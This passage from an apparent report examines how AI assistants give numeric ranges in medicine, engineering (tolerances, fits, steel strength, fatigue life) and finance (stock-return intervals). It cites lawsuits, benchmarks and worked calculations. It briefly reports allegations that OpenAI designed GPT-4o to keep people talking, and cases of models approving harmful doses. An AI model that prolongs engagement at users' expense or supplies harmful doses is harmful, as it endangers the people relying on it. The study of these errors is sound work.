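Nobody can work out a rate of harm from these cases, because nobody knows how many people acted on similar answers and came to no harm, or avoided harm because of them. OpenAI says 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about healthcare. Three lawsuits would be compatible with serious harm to one in a million of them each day, which is about 14,600 injuries a year, or to one in a billion, which is about 15 a year.

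Many harms probably never become public. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that when AI guidance hurts someone, no record exists outside the platform, users have no channel for reporting it, and independent researchers can't measure the consequences. Winters is a partial exception because his medical notes mention ChatGPT, but they do so only because he told his doctors about it. A patient who is too ill or embarrassed, or who has died, won't tell a doctor, and relatives may never see the conversation.

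A lack of lawsuits is weak evidence that nobody was harmed. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Quartz, citing the New York Times, describes the Winters suit of July 2026 as apparently the first to claim that AI health advice directly harmed someone who had asked a chatbot medical questions. Other people were probably harmed in the three and a half years before that.

The cases that reach court are unusual. Lawsuits are expensive, so lawyers favour deaths and near-deaths with a surviving chat log. Someone who felt ill for a day after taking slightly too much of a painkiller has no reason to sue, and neither does someone whom ChatGPT rightly sent to hospital. Few of the suits against OpenAI concern numbers. The twelve others that a California court coordinated in February 2026 are about psychological harm, such as reinforced delusions, according to National Law Review's *California Superior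 Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

The Nelson and Winters suits are not fully independent evidence either. Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center brought both. In each, they argue that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to keep people talking, and they ask the court to suspend ChatGPT Health, a newer product that lets users connect their medical records. The similarity may reflect a real flaw in the model, the lawyers' choice of cases and arguments, or both.

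All three suits name OpenAI, but this doesn't show that ChatGPT is more dangerous than its competitors, because ChatGPT has very many users. A product with more users will have more injured users even at the same rate of harm.

Lawsuits also lag behind the technology. The Nelson and Winters families each waited about a year to sue, and by then OpenAI had retired the model. On the painkiller questions, GPT-5.6-terra approved forbidden doses less than a third as often as GPT-4o-mini, so a count of injuries from 2025 could overstate the danger of a current model. But newer models aren't necessarily safe. The Nelson complaint cites a test of ChatGPT Health, launched in 2026, with 960 answers to 60 clinician-written cases. According to PPC Land's summary, ChatGPT Health missed more than half of the high-risk emergencies. The plaintiffs selected that study because it helps them, but it has a known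 number of cases, which a lawsuit doesn't.

Any count of range errors also depends on which cases are included. In the widely reported bromide poisoning case, a man replaced his table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. Including this case would inflate the count, because the error was a harmful substitution and didn't involve a numeric range.

### Better reporting

ECRI put misuse of AI chatbots first in its 2026 hazard ranking. The ranking shows hospitals where to direct their attention, but it doesn't include injury counts, so it can't be used to estimate how often a wrong range hurts someone.

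In August 2026 ECRI extended its incident reporting to AI errors, which partly provides the channel that Menczer found missing. Unlike lawsuits, which almost never involve near misses, these reports could include cases such as a pharmacist catching a wrong dose before the patient takes it. Someone still has to notice that an AI answer played a part. A clinician may notice when a patient mentions a chatbot, but a person who adjusts a dose alone at home and feels worse may blame the illness.

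A useful report of a case involving a numeric range would need the exact question and answer, the model's version, what the patient had told the model, and what the patient then took. Readers need the patient's details to tell a wrong range from one that would be correct for somebody else. They also need the amount taken to tell whether the patient followed the range, which is still unclear in the Nelson case.

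British health charities want the government to require something similar. In November 2026 Liver UK (2026) joined Cancer Research UK, Macmillan, the British Heart Foundation and others in an open letter to the minister for AI. They asked for safety standards for AI-generated health information and for monitoring of its effects on patient safety and health inequalities. They also want AI companies to base this information on trusted British sources. Monitoring inequalities would be directly relevant to the liver ranges, because a single range for everyone does the most harm to the people who differ most from the group it came from.

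## Engineering: tolerances, fits and material values

An engineering number usually passes through a drawing, a machine and an inspection before anyone depends on it. Some are permitted ranges, such as the limits on a shaft, and others are estimated ranges, such as the likely strength of a steel. Researchers have mostly tested whether models can read drawings, recall single values and produce working designs. Few tests require a range, so calculations show the consequences of a wrong one more clearly than experiments do.

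### Tolerances and fits

A tolerance is how much a dimension may vary. If a drawing gives a length as 40 ± 0.1 mm, any part between 39.9 and 40.1 mm is acceptable. Writing a tolerance beside every dimension would clutter the drawing, so designers usually name a general tolerance class in the title block, which covers every dimension without its own tolerance. In the "medium" class of the standard ISO 2768, for example, a 25 mm length may be off by 0.2 mm either way.

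A fit describes how two mating parts, such as a shaft and its hole, go together. The standard ISO 286 gives each fit a code, such as H7/g6, with a capital letter for the hole and a small letter for the shaft. The letters show where each part's permitted size range lies relative to the nominal size, and the numbers show how wide the range is. An H hole is never smaller than the nominal size and a g shaft is always slightly below it, so the shaft slides in with little play.

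The code contains no millimetres. Those come from tables in which each row covers a band of sizes, and 25 mm falls in the band from 18 to 30 mm. There the hole's limits are +0.021 and 0 mm, and the shaft's are −0.007 and −0.020 mm. The tightest pairing is the smallest hole with the largest shaft, and the loosest is the reverse:

smallest clearance = 25.000 − 24.993 = 0.007 mm

largest clearance = 25.021 − 24.980 = 0.041 mm

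Suppose an assistant reads the next row down by mistake.

| Row used for a 25 mm H7/g6 fit | Hole (mm) | Shaft (mm) | Clearance (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 30 mm (correct) | 25.000 to 25.021 | 24.980 to 24.993 | 0.007 to 0.041 |
| 30 to 50 mm (wrong) | 25.000 to 25.025 | 24.975 to 24.991 | 0.009 to 0.050 |

The wrong answer looks as plausible as the right one. If a machinist aims for the middle of the wrong ranges, and the limits are three standard deviations to each side, about 13% of the shafts will be too small and about 2% of the holes too large. An inspector with the correct table would reject these parts, but one who asked the same assistant might pass them all. The shafts would still slide, but more loosely than the designer intended.

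A wrong letter changes the fit far more than a wrong row does. H7/p6 is a press fit, with a shaft between 25.022 and 25.035 mm, larger than any hole within the H7 limits. But somebody would notice that mistake as soon as the shaft would not slide in, whereas the wrong row could go unnoticed for the life of the machine.

It isn't known how often assistants pick the wrong table row when looking up a fit. However, *AECBench* (2025), a benchmark for architecture, engineering and construction, lists complex calculation and interpreting tables in building codes among the tested models' main weaknesses.

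### Tight tolerances and understated spread

An unnecessarily tight tolerance costs money. Suppose a machine makes parts to within ±0.1 mm, where 0.1 mm is three standard deviations. If the drawing allows ±0.1 mm, the shop scraps about 0.3% of the parts. If an assistant recommends ±0.05 mm to be safe, the shop will scrap about 13% of the parts from the same machine and soon notice the cost.

Understating the spread in manufactured dimensions, material strength or load is more dangerous than overstating it, because the design passes the calculation and the product fails later.

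Take five parts stacked end to end, each made to ±0.1 mm, with an allowed error of ±0.25 mm in the total length. In the worst case all five are at the same limit and the total is off by 0.5 mm, which is too much. But this hardly ever happens, so engineers often add the standard deviations as squares instead. Each part has a standard deviation of 0.1 / 3 ≈ 0.033 mm, which gives:

standard deviation of the total = √5 × 0.033 ≈ 0.075 mm

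The allowed 0.25 mm is then about 3.35 standard deviations, and about 0.08% of assemblies fall outside it. If the ±0.1 mm came from an assistant's memory and the real process only holds ±0.15 mm, the same 0.25 mm is 2.24 standard deviations and about 2.5% of assemblies fail. Making the spread 1.5 times as large therefore causes about 30 times as many failures.

| True spread, as a multiple of the stated one | Assemblies outside ±0.25 mm |
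|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.08% |
| 1.3 | 1.0% |
| 1.5 | 2.5% |
| 2.0 | 9.4% |

On general questions and forecasts, the better models understated the spread by factors of about 1.3 to 2. No one has tested whether they do the same for machining processes, but even a factor of 1.3 would multiply the failures by 12.

If the shop measured every part and scrapped those outside ±0.1 mm, it would lose nearly one part in 20. About 1% of assemblies would still fail, because more of the remaining parts lie near the limits than the original calculation assumed.

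The calculation also assumes that errors are independent and centred on the target. If a worn tool makes every part 0.03 mm too long, the total shifts by 0.15 mm and about 9% of assemblies fail, even though the stated spread is correct. A bare "±0.1 mm" from an assistant doesn't show whether the process is centred.

An assistant also needs to say which method it used. The lecture *Introduction to the Mechanical Design of Accelerators* (2026) works through an assembly with a movable blade for a machine at CERN. One distance had to be 10 ± 0.5 mm, and adding up the tolerances gave ±0.61 mm, so the design failed. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares would have given a smaller total, and the design might have passed. Both methods are valid, but a user who sees only the final number can't tell how much risk it carries.

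Software can do this arithmetic reliably. In *Mechanical Engineering Skills*, Chandrasekhar, Barkley and colleagues (2026) present 33 add-on tools for AI agents, one of which calculates tolerance stacks by worst case, root sum of squares and random simulation. The instructions require every important number to come from a script with declared inputs, not from the model's own arithmetic. Chandrasekhar and colleagues haven't yet compared agents with and without the tools. The tools should prevent arithmetic errors, but a script that receives ±0.1 mm for a process that actually holds ±0.15 mm will still return 0.08%.

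### Material strength and fatigue life

The best engineering evidence on interval estimates is about steel. *SteelAgent* (Volkov, Sultimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model passes the user's question to a statistical model that predicts tensile strength, the stress at which the steel breaks. For one heat-treated steel, the statistical model predicted 1,746 megapascals, with a 90% interval of 1,546 to 1,945. The language model only selects the tools and explains the result, so the interval doesn't depend on its memory.

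Volkov and colleagues held back different parts of the data, then checked how many of the 90% intervals contained the measured strength. This coverage depended on how familiar the steel was.

| What the statistical model had not seen | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Individual records only | 91.0% | 378 MPa |
| The grade of steel | 83.1% | 357 MPa |
| The whole family of steels | 76.1% | 385 MPa |
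| The source of the data | 37.6% | 412 MPa |

The intervals were almost perfectly calibrated for familiar steels but far too narrow for data from a new source. Their width hardly changed between the two, so a user would have had no warning. The system uses a form of conformal prediction, whose coverage is guaranteed only when new cases resemble the old ones. The guarantee may not hold for a new supplier's steel.

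The effect on safety can be large. Suppose a part needs a strength of at least 1,500 MPa. If the interval of 1,546 to 1,945 is accurate and strength is normally distributed, there is about a 2% chance that the steel is too weak. That chance rises to about 7% if the true spread is as large as the 76.1% coverage suggests, and to about 27% at 37.6% coverage. The last figure is rough because some of the misses for new sources probably come from predictions that are too high or too low overall, rather than from narrow intervals. Volkov and colleagues use a similar formula to score whether a steel meets a specification, and warn that the formula needs checking against real passes and failures before use.

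Language models' estimates of material properties can be accurate in one case and far off in the next. In *Benchmarking language models and agents for scientific reasoning in evolving materials laboratories* (2026), a model estimated how many times a metal could bear a repeated load before breaking. At a stress of 450 MPa, it first gave 150,000 cycles, then 100,000 after a search, close to the reference value of 106,000. At 200 MPa, it gave 3,000,000 cycles before and after searching. The reference value was 740,000, so the metal would break after about a quarter of the predicted cycles.

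Measurements of related alloys used a different stress ratio (the lowest stress in each cycle divided by the highest), which may have contributed to the error. If so, a genuine source could have misled an engineer because its data came from different test conditions. In a separate comparison, the model put an alloy's strength before heat treatment at 320 MPa, while the reference value was 299 MPa. The usual safety margin would probably cover that 7% error, but not necessarily a fourfold error in fatigue life.

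### Recalled workshop values

Machinists look up many numbers, such as drill sizes, cutting speeds and coating thicknesses. *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models* (Hoang, Gorsich and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the danger of a wrong value with an answer that recommends an 8 mm drill for a ¼-20 tap, the tool that cuts a quarter-inch screw thread. A quarter of an inch is 6.35 mm, so the hole would be wider than the tap, and the tap would cut nothing. The usual drill is about 5.1 mm. A range can mislead even when it contains the right value. If the recommended cutting speed is 100 feet per minute and an assistant gives 50 to 150, a machinist who picks the top of that range will cut 50% too fast.

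Hoang and colleagues found that giving models extracts from machining documents reduced made-up numbers by 22 percentage points, and that a small open model then matched GPT-4o. These results probably overstate the benefit in a real workshop. GPT-4o had written the questions from the same documents that supplied the extracts, so the documents usually contained the answer.

*LLM-ADAM* (2026) comes closest to testing the permitted ranges that models supply. It describes a system for spotting bad settings before a 3D print starts. In preliminary tests, the ranges that general models recalled for a printer and material could differ from those in the manuals. The system therefore reads the manuals and leaves a setting blank if it isn't in them.

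Liu, Cui and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *LLM Evaluation Based on Aerospace Manufacturing Expertise*, giving eleven models 2,480 multiple-choice questions on aircraft manufacturing. Each question had six options, one or more of them correct, and an answer counted only if it selected every correct option and no others. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best at 50.75%, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 49.37%, while GPT-4o scored 44.0%. These scores are far above the roughly 2% expected from random guessing. The best score on the materials questions was lower, at 42.92%.

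Google's Gemini also wrote the questions, and experts reviewed only about 300 of the roughly 7,500. This may have helped the Gemini model rank first. *TMIQ* (Olowe and Chitnis, 2025), a benchmark on electronic test equipment, found that models generally score higher on questions written by a model from their own family.

Liu and colleagues also describe a commercial model that, when asked how to treat titanium fasteners for a Boeing 787, recommended "electroless nickel plating with 15-20µm thickness". They say that a Chinese aviation standard forbids nickel on titanium fasteners, because hydrogen can make the metal brittle, and requires a different treatment. A Chinese standard may not govern an American aircraft. But if nickel is the wrong coating, the precise thickness range only makes a wrong answer sound more expert.

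The electronics test had two parts. In one, models had to rank the correct answer first among about 21 options. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did so on about a third of 3,000 questions, and the models tended to do worst on questions about measuring instruments. In the other, they had to write the exact command for an oscilloscope, an instrument that displays electrical signals, and succeeded 56% to 73% of the time. Olowe and Chitnis found that models knew few of the commands without the programming manual but chose well when they had it. Those models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

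### Reading tolerances from drawings

If the drawing gives the tolerance, the assistant only has to read it. Models have improved considerably at reading drawings but still make too many mistakes to replace a human reader.

AI assistants were poor at extracting tolerances from engineering drawings in 2024. Khan, Chen and colleagues tested models on 400 drawings in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Model for Automated Engineering Drawing Information Extraction* (2024). The models had to extract geometric tolerances, which specify such things as how flat a surface must be. GPT-4o found only 25% of the entries, and 41% of what it reported was wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 37%, but 56% of what it reported was wrong. A far smaller model that the researchers trained for the task found 51%, and 23% of what it reported was wrong.

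Missing a tolerance can do more harm than misreading it, because a machinist who doesn't know about the tolerance will apply the general tolerance class from the title block, which is usually much looser.

Newer models read individual labels well. *MechVQA* (Kou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 20,778 questions built from 3,281 mechanical drawings, with about a tenth held back for testing. On dimensions and annotations, GPT-4o scored 75.9%, GPT-5 85.0% and Gemini 3 Pro 87.7%. A small model trained on the other questions reached 90.7%. These scores may overstate the models' accuracy, because Kou and colleagues filtered many of the questions to keep only those on which several strong models agreed about the answer, which would remove some of the hardest cases.

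Kou and colleagues also tested whether models could spot faults in drawings, including some that experts had planted, such as wrong sizes and missing dimensions. Gemini 3 Pro got 78.4% of these questions right and GPT-5 got 71.0%. An assistant that accurate could be useful as a second reader of drawings, like the models that caught errors in prescriptions.

Whole drawings are harder for models. *LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 377 questions about 107 complete sheets, and gave credit only if every essential part of an answer was correct. On mechanical drawings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 58.8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 57.5% and GPT-5.5 41.0%.

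In a sample of model errors that Li and colleagues classified, 47% were failures to work out how parts of the drawing relate to each other, and only 12% were failures to understand a local detail, such as a number. A model can read "±0.02" correctly and attach it to the wrong hole. The tolerance is on the drawing, so checking that the number appears there won't reveal the error.

When four models received overlapping close-ups as well as the full drawing, their average accuracy across mechanical, architectural and transport drawings rose from 36% to 49%. But when a model chose the close-ups by first predicting which parts of the drawing were relevant, the average on mechanical drawings fell from 44% to 36%, perhaps because the model sometimes picked the wrong parts.

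### Planning and designing parts

Making a part requires getting many numbers right in sequence. In *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*, Andy, a mechanical engineer who co-founded the company Amodo, describes a weekend test in which models, including Claude Opus 4.6, worked from drawings of two parts to plan the steps for making them on a lathe. Andy scored each plan on 30 to 50 points, such as whether the finished diameters were within tolerance. None of the models produced a plan for the harder part that would have worked from start to finish.

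The models handled tolerances better than this suggests. They usually aimed for the middle of the tolerance band, which leaves the most room for error on both sides. They struggled when the tolerance wasn't written beside the feature. For example, a tolerance class in the drawing's title block meant that the machinist should cut a 10 mm screw thread slightly undersize, and all but a few attempts missed this. The models also sometimes confused a 12 mm diameter with an 8 mm one. Asking them to review their own plans didn't improve the scores, even with 20 lines of hints about common mistakes.

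Each plan has 30 to 50 points to get right, so small error rates add up. A model that gets each point right 98% of the time, independently, would produce a perfect 40-point plan only 45% of the time. Andy notes that some mistakes are harmless, such as choosing a holding device that works but takes longer to set up. Even so, most plans that scored below 100% would have failed.

Design is harder to score because many designs can satisfy the same requirements. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues) checks each proposed design with a simulation or a similar automatic test. Its benchmark has 101 tasks in nine fields, and each model made three attempts at every task it could take. OpenAI's o3 had the highest overall pass rate, 34.4%. On structures, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed half of its attempts. On mechanical systems, the best result was 28.6%, or six of 21 attempts, and GPT-4o passed none.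 There were only seven of these tasks, so solving one more on all three attempts would have raised the best mechanical score by 14 points.

These models are from 2025 or earlier, and their successors are probably much better. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested many open models on building mechanical simulations and found that performance kept rising with model size and release date.

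Average scores can also hide unreliable answers. Heesch, Eilermann and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Real-World Engineering Tasks*, asked four models over 100 questions about production plants and product design, repeated each question, and scored only the worst answer. This is a sensible rule for engineering, where one bad answer can ruin a part. GPT-4o was generally the best of the four, and even under this rule it did well on some tasks, scoring 0.91 out of 1 for tracking a production system as the researchers changed it step by step. None of the questions asked for a tolerance, but scoring questions about fits the same way would show how often an assistant reads the wrong row.

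### From a wrong number to a failed part

Someone who takes a wrong dose may be ill within hours, and an investigator can find the cause in the chat log. Harm from a wrong engineering number is less likely to be so easy to trace, so a short list of public incidents would be weak evidence that relying on assistants for these numbers is safe.

Inspection catches some errors early, but not those in the drawing itself. Safety margins hide others, because a bracket built for twice the expected load will survive a moderate error in its strength. The engineer who signs the drawing is responsible for the numbers in it, and so has a strong reason to check them.

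Firms also have little reason to publish. They bear the cost of scrap themselves, and a company that admits to using an unchecked figure from a chatbot risks a lawsuit. An investigator who finds that a bolt was too weak will look for the faulty calculation but may not ask where its inputs came from. Confidential schemes such as CROSS, which lets engineers in Britain report structural safety concerns without being named publicly, could record near misses, but the person reporting would have to know and state that an assistant supplied the number.

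Incidents could also be rare because engineers seldom act on the assistants' numbers, in which case incidents could rise as use grows. If inspection is catching the errors, workshops that use assistants should see more scrap and rework from wrong specifications, whereas low use should leave both unchanged. Firms could check this in their own quality records if they noted where each tolerance and material value came from.

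Some failures will also take years to appear. The fatigue estimate was 3,000,000 cycles, against a reference of 740,000. If a machine loads the part once a minute, day and night, the estimate implies nearly six years of service, but the part would break after about 17 months. Replacing it every three years would seem cautious based on the estimate, but it would be too late.

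## Finance: forecast ranges and the size of losses

Investors can't check next year's return before buying a stock, the way a workshop can measure a shaft before using it, so they usually find out that a range was too narrow by losing money. In the most detailed test of such ranges, mentioned earlier, more returns fell above GPT-4o's intervals than below them, though GPT-4o is now an old model.

### How a range turns into a decision

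Suppose an investor is willing to lose $1,000 on a stock in a bad month. If an assistant forecasts a return between −10% and 12%, the investor can divide $1,000 by 10% and buy $10,000 of the stock. If the low end should have been −20%, the investor should have bought only $5,000, and a bad month will cost $2,000 instead of $1,000.

Banks and funds make a similar calculation with value at risk, the loss a portfolio should have only a small, stated chance of exceeding over a stated period. An 80% interval should leave a 10% chance of a result below its low end, so this investor's one-month value at risk is $1,000 at the 90% level, though the investor can still lose far more.

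A saver who wants $100,000 in 20 years, and hears that returns will be 6% to 8% a year, might plan for the low end and invest $31,200 now. If the return is 3%, the money will grow to only about $56,000.

A range can also affect whether someone hedges, which means paying to limit a possible loss. A put option, for example, gives a shareholder the right to sell at a set price even if the market price falls below it. If the forecast range stays above that price, the option looks like a waste of money. A range that is too narrow therefore discourages people from hedging against price falls outside it.

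### GPT-4o's ranges for monthly returns

For that test, Chen and colleagues picked 50 random months between 1926 and 2023 and ten stocks of different sizes for each month. They gave GPT-4o only each stock's past monthly returns, without the company's name, and asked for the next month's expected return and the two ends of an 80% interval. Of the 500 answers, 485 were usable.

They compared these intervals with a simple alternative, the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the same past returns. With ten years of data, this range leaves out roughly the 12 worst months and the 12 best.

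| | GPT-4o | Past percentiles | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average low end | −10.8% | −10.7% | |
| Average high end | 10.3% | 14.1% | |
| Average width | 21.1 points | 24.8 points | |
| Returns inside the interval | 69.3% | 78.0% | 80% |
| Returns below it | 11.4% | 11.4% | 10% |
| Returns above it | 19.3% | 10.6% | 10% |

A spreadsheet formula using only the data in the prompt would have done better than GPT-4o. The low ends of their ranges were almost identical on average, and the whole difference came from the high end. A stock can't fall by more than 100%, but it can rise by more than that, so very good months tend to be more extreme than very bad ones. GPT-4o's average range didn't reflect this because it was nearly symmetrical around zero.

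Chance could explain why 11.4% of returns fell below the interval rather than 10%, but not why 19.3% fell above it. However, stocks tend to rise and fall together within a month, so 485 forecasts from 50 months contain less information than 485 independent ones.

GPT-4o's intervals widened in about the right way as the prompt asked for higher confidence levels (60%, 80%, 90% and 98%), unlike the GPT-4o-mini intervals in the earlier tests of general knowledge. GPT-4o's intervals were still narrower than the past returns implied, and the shortfall was larger at the higher levels.

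### Who loses money on the misses

A shareholder who relied on the low end of GPT-4o's forecast range would have seen a worse result in about one month in nine, instead of one in ten. Historical percentiles had the same small error.

The more frequent misses above the interval hurt short sellers, who borrow a stock and sell it, hoping to buy it back for less. These misses also hurt sellers of call options, who collect a fee for promising to sell a stock at a set price and can lose heavily if the market price rises far above it.

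The error also makes these positions too large. A short seller with a $1,000 loss limit would bet about $9,700 against a stock based on the average high end of 10.3%, but about $7,100 based on the 14.1% from past returns.

This should give shareholders little reassurance, because the low end of an interval indicates only how often to expect a worse loss, not how large that loss will be. One in 20 of the actual returns in the study was a loss of 15.7% or more, nearly one and a half times the average low end.

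GPT-4o's expected returns were also too high. Its forecasts averaged 2.0% a month, while actual returns averaged 1.38% in the data it had just been given and 1.12% in the months that followed. Fewer than 1% of its forecasts were negative. When Chen and colleagues asked for the average monthly return over the next ten years, the answers averaged 4.11%. At that rate, $1,000 would grow to about $125,000 in ten years, compared with about $5,200 at 1.38%. Some of the answers may have been yearly returns given by mistake, but a saver who used them as monthly returns would put away far too little.

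### Trends, prompts and a revised summary

Investors often expect a recent trend to continue, and GPT-4o's forecasts followed recent trends more strongly than people's did. Chen and colleagues had it rank stocks in 1,283 contests from Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten stocks by how well they expected them to do the following week. They gave it 12 weeks of returns for each stock, and it mostly ranked the stocks in the order of their latest weekly returns, although weekly gains tended to reverse slightly. Its forecasts followed trends even in simulated data in which good months usually came after bad ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave similar forecasts for the whole market.

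The way a user presents the data also affects the forecast. GPT-4o's forecasts were about 1.8 percentage points a month higher when given a bar chart of returns than when given a line chart of prices for the same stocks. An investor who uploads a screenshot probably doesn't know that the type of chart can change the answer.

Better prompts helped only a little. The researchers tried four changes to the interval question, such as telling the model to think step by step or to avoid human biases, and the best result was 71.9% coverage. For the bias towards recent trends, the most effective prompt included a summary of research on that bias and reduced the weight on the latest month by about a third. *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*, Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by Clifton Green, one of the researchers, also gives a third as the upper limit. GPT-4o could list these biases correctly when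 asked, so an assistant's good explanation of overconfidence is no evidence that its own ranges avoid it.

Chen and colleagues' assessment of GPT-4o became less favourable as they revised their paper. In the September 2024 version, they concluded that language models "are better at gauging risks than humans". That version used 10,000 stock-months, and the model's 80% intervals contained 76.9% of the returns, about two percentage points fewer than intervals based on past percentiles did. In the December 2025 version, the gap is almost nine points, and the summary describes the model's intervals as too narrow. They still rate the model above human forecasters on risk, but with more reservations.

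It isn't clear why the coverage dropped. The researchers made the later sample much smaller so they could run more variations of the test. But ranges based on past percentiles had similar coverage in both samples (79.0% and 78.0%), so the later months can't have been much harder to predict. OpenAI may have updated GPT-4o between the two runs.

### Comparison with finance executives

Most of the human forecasters in this comparison are chief financial officers. In a 2013 paper, Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey analysed more than 13,300 forecasts of the American stock market's return over the next year. The executives' 80% intervals contained the actual return only 36% of the time. Harvey gave 11% to 18% as an example of a typical range, according to Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication. Executives who were more overconfident about the market also invested and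 borrowed more aggressively at their own companies.

The executives understated the spread by a factor of about 2.7 and GPT-4o by about 1.25, using the same method as for the general questions earlier. This comparison may make GPT-4o look much better than it is, because the tasks differed. GPT-4o was given ten years of returns and had to forecast only one month ahead. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Samuel Hartzmark and Abigail Sussman in which people also gave better intervals after seeing past returns.

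The executives' 36% is also less certain than it would be with 13,300 independent forecasts. The forecasts came from ten years of quarterly surveys, so they covered only about 40 different outcomes, many of which overlapped. A single crash could have made thousands of forecasts wrong at once.

### Optimistic forecasts from newer models

*Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 on 396 forecasts for large American companies. For each forecast, the model could look up the prices, news and market indicators available on a given date between May 2025 and June 2026. It then forecast the stock's return over a period of one day to about six months.

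The models predicted a gain in 69% to 70% of cases, but only 51% of the returns were positive. The predicted change was typically 37% to 44% of the size of the actual one, so a model might forecast a 4% change for a stock that then moved 10%.

Each model gave a single number and no range, so neither result shows that the models' ranges are too narrow. Suppose a stock is equally likely to rise 10% or fall 8%. The average outcome is a 1% gain, so "1%, probably between −10% and 12%" is a good forecast. The stock will move 8 or 10 times as far as the central forecast, but the result will still fall within the range. When returns are hard to predict, a good central forecast should normally be smaller than the actual move.

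Guo and colleagues count small forecasts as a weakness because their scoring method rewards bold ones. For a stock that gains 5%, a forecast of 3% earns about 75 points out of 100, a forecast of 0.5% earns about 18, and a forecast in the wrong direction earns none. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model can tell big moves from small ones, but a cautious forecaster would score badly.

The errors also need different remedies. An optimistic forecast must be lowered and an interval that is too narrow widened. A small central forecast may need no correction, as long as the user doesn't mistake it for the most the stock is likely to move. Someone who reads "2%" that way will buy too much, just as they would if the assistant had given too narrow an interval.

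Training reduced the optimism more than prompts had reduced GPT-4o's biases. After the researchers trained a mid-sized open model on past stock forecasts, it predicted gains 54% of the time and scored 54.7 overall, compared with 52.4 for GLM-5.3. Its forecasts also grew to 86% of the size of the actual moves, although the training directly rewarded this.

All of these scores are inflated because the researchers kept only cases in which the evidence available at the time pointed towards what later happened. In the last test period, 130 of 412 cases passed this filter. On all 412, a simple rule that assumes recent trends will continue scored 28.3, ahead of GPT-5.6 (26.6), Claude Fable 5 (25.3) and GLM-5.3 (19.3).

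### When the model already knows the answer

The three commercial models' scores fell by roughly 15 to 45 points between the first test period and the third, while the trend rule stayed near 42. All three models came out between June and August 2026, so their training text may have included news of what happened to the stocks in 2025. The researchers' own models, built on one released before the first test date, lost only two or three points. Guo and colleagues don't establish the cause, but memorized outcomes would explain this pattern well.

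Memory is a general problem for back-tests, in which researchers ask a model for a forecast as of some past date and compare it with what happened. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found that GPT-4o could recall the exact closing value of a stock index on some dates. They then told it to ignore everything after 2010 and predict whether economic growth in each quarter would be above its long-run average. It was right for 97.6% of quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of later quarters covered by its training data, but for only two of the five quarters after that data ended.

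Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, gave GPT-5 multiple-choice questions about past inflation rates, stock prices and interest-rate decisions. It answered 76% correctly, compared with about 27% expected from guessing, but claimed to know the answer only 38% of the time. When prompted to answer as of a date before the event, it claimed to know the outcome 1% of the time, down from 39%, but its accuracy stayed about the same.

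Hiding a company's name doesn't always stop a model from identifying it. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed the names, numbers, places and dates from a furniture maker's call with investors, and GPT-4o still identified the company, the quarter and the year.

In *Profit Mirage* (2025), Li, Zeng and colleagues measured how this can affect trading results. They ran five published trading systems, all using GPT-4o, on two six-month periods in which the market rose 13.8% and 13.4%. The first was in 2021, inside the model's training data, and the second was in 2024, after it. The systems' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the second period. The periods may have differed in other ways, so memory may not account for the whole drop. But *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), which used a different method, also attributes a meaningful share of models' apparent forecasting skill to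 memory, and the effect disappeared after the training data ended.

The problem may be smaller for some tasks. In *Out of the Black Box*, Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026) had GPT-4o judge whether news stories were good or bad for a company's stock. The probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers tend to be unusually concentrated when it is recalling a return from memory, but they were no more concentrated for stories from before the end of its training data than for later ones. The probabilities also helped to identify the better forecasts. A portfolio based on the more certain forecasts earned about 20% more for the risk it took than one based on all of them. Asking the model how confident it was, which is the only option most users have, brought no such improvement.

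If a model has memorized some of the past returns in a test, its ranges will have better coverage in the test than in use. Suppose it has memorized a third of the returns, and its 80% intervals contain all of those and 70% of the others. The test will show coverage of 80% (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.7), which matches the stated level. But when an investor uses the model to forecast next month's return, the interval will have only a 70% chance of containing it.

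Researchers can prevent a model from remembering outcomes by using only events from after its training data ended, as Qin and Andriushchenko did for their forecasting questions. Chen and colleagues couldn't do this in their GPT-4o stock test because they used returns going back to 1926, but they removed the companies' names. They also checked the model's trend-following on stocks from 2024, after its training data ended, and found much the same behaviour. They didn't check the intervals this way. If memory affected the intervals, it probably raised their coverage, which would be below 69% without it.

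### Reported losses

In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults, 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice, according to PBS News' *When managing your money, take a chatbot's 'confidence' with a grain of salt* (2026). The survey came from Pearl.com, a platform for professional services, which has an interest in showing that people need professionals.

The 19% figure is hard to believe if it refers to all adults. In Gallup's 2026 survey, only about 14% of American adults had used AI for financial guidance in the past year, and not all of them can have lost money. The figure may cover only people who had taken a chatbot's advice, or it may include losses at any time.

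A loss also doesn't prove that the advice was bad. Someone who buys a sensible fund can easily be $100 down a month later, and an investor whose result is worse than the low end of a range may have been given a good range and had bad luck. In the drug cases, by contrast, a doctor can tell that a single dose was wrong by comparing it with the label.

Forecast ranges from chatbots could influence people's savings even if they never ask for one. Green points out that companies could combine chatbots with robo-advisers, which choose investments for customers automatically. If the chatbot interprets the robo-adviser's recommendations for customers, optimistic ranges could affect the savings of many households at once.

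### Retirement, tax and loan figures

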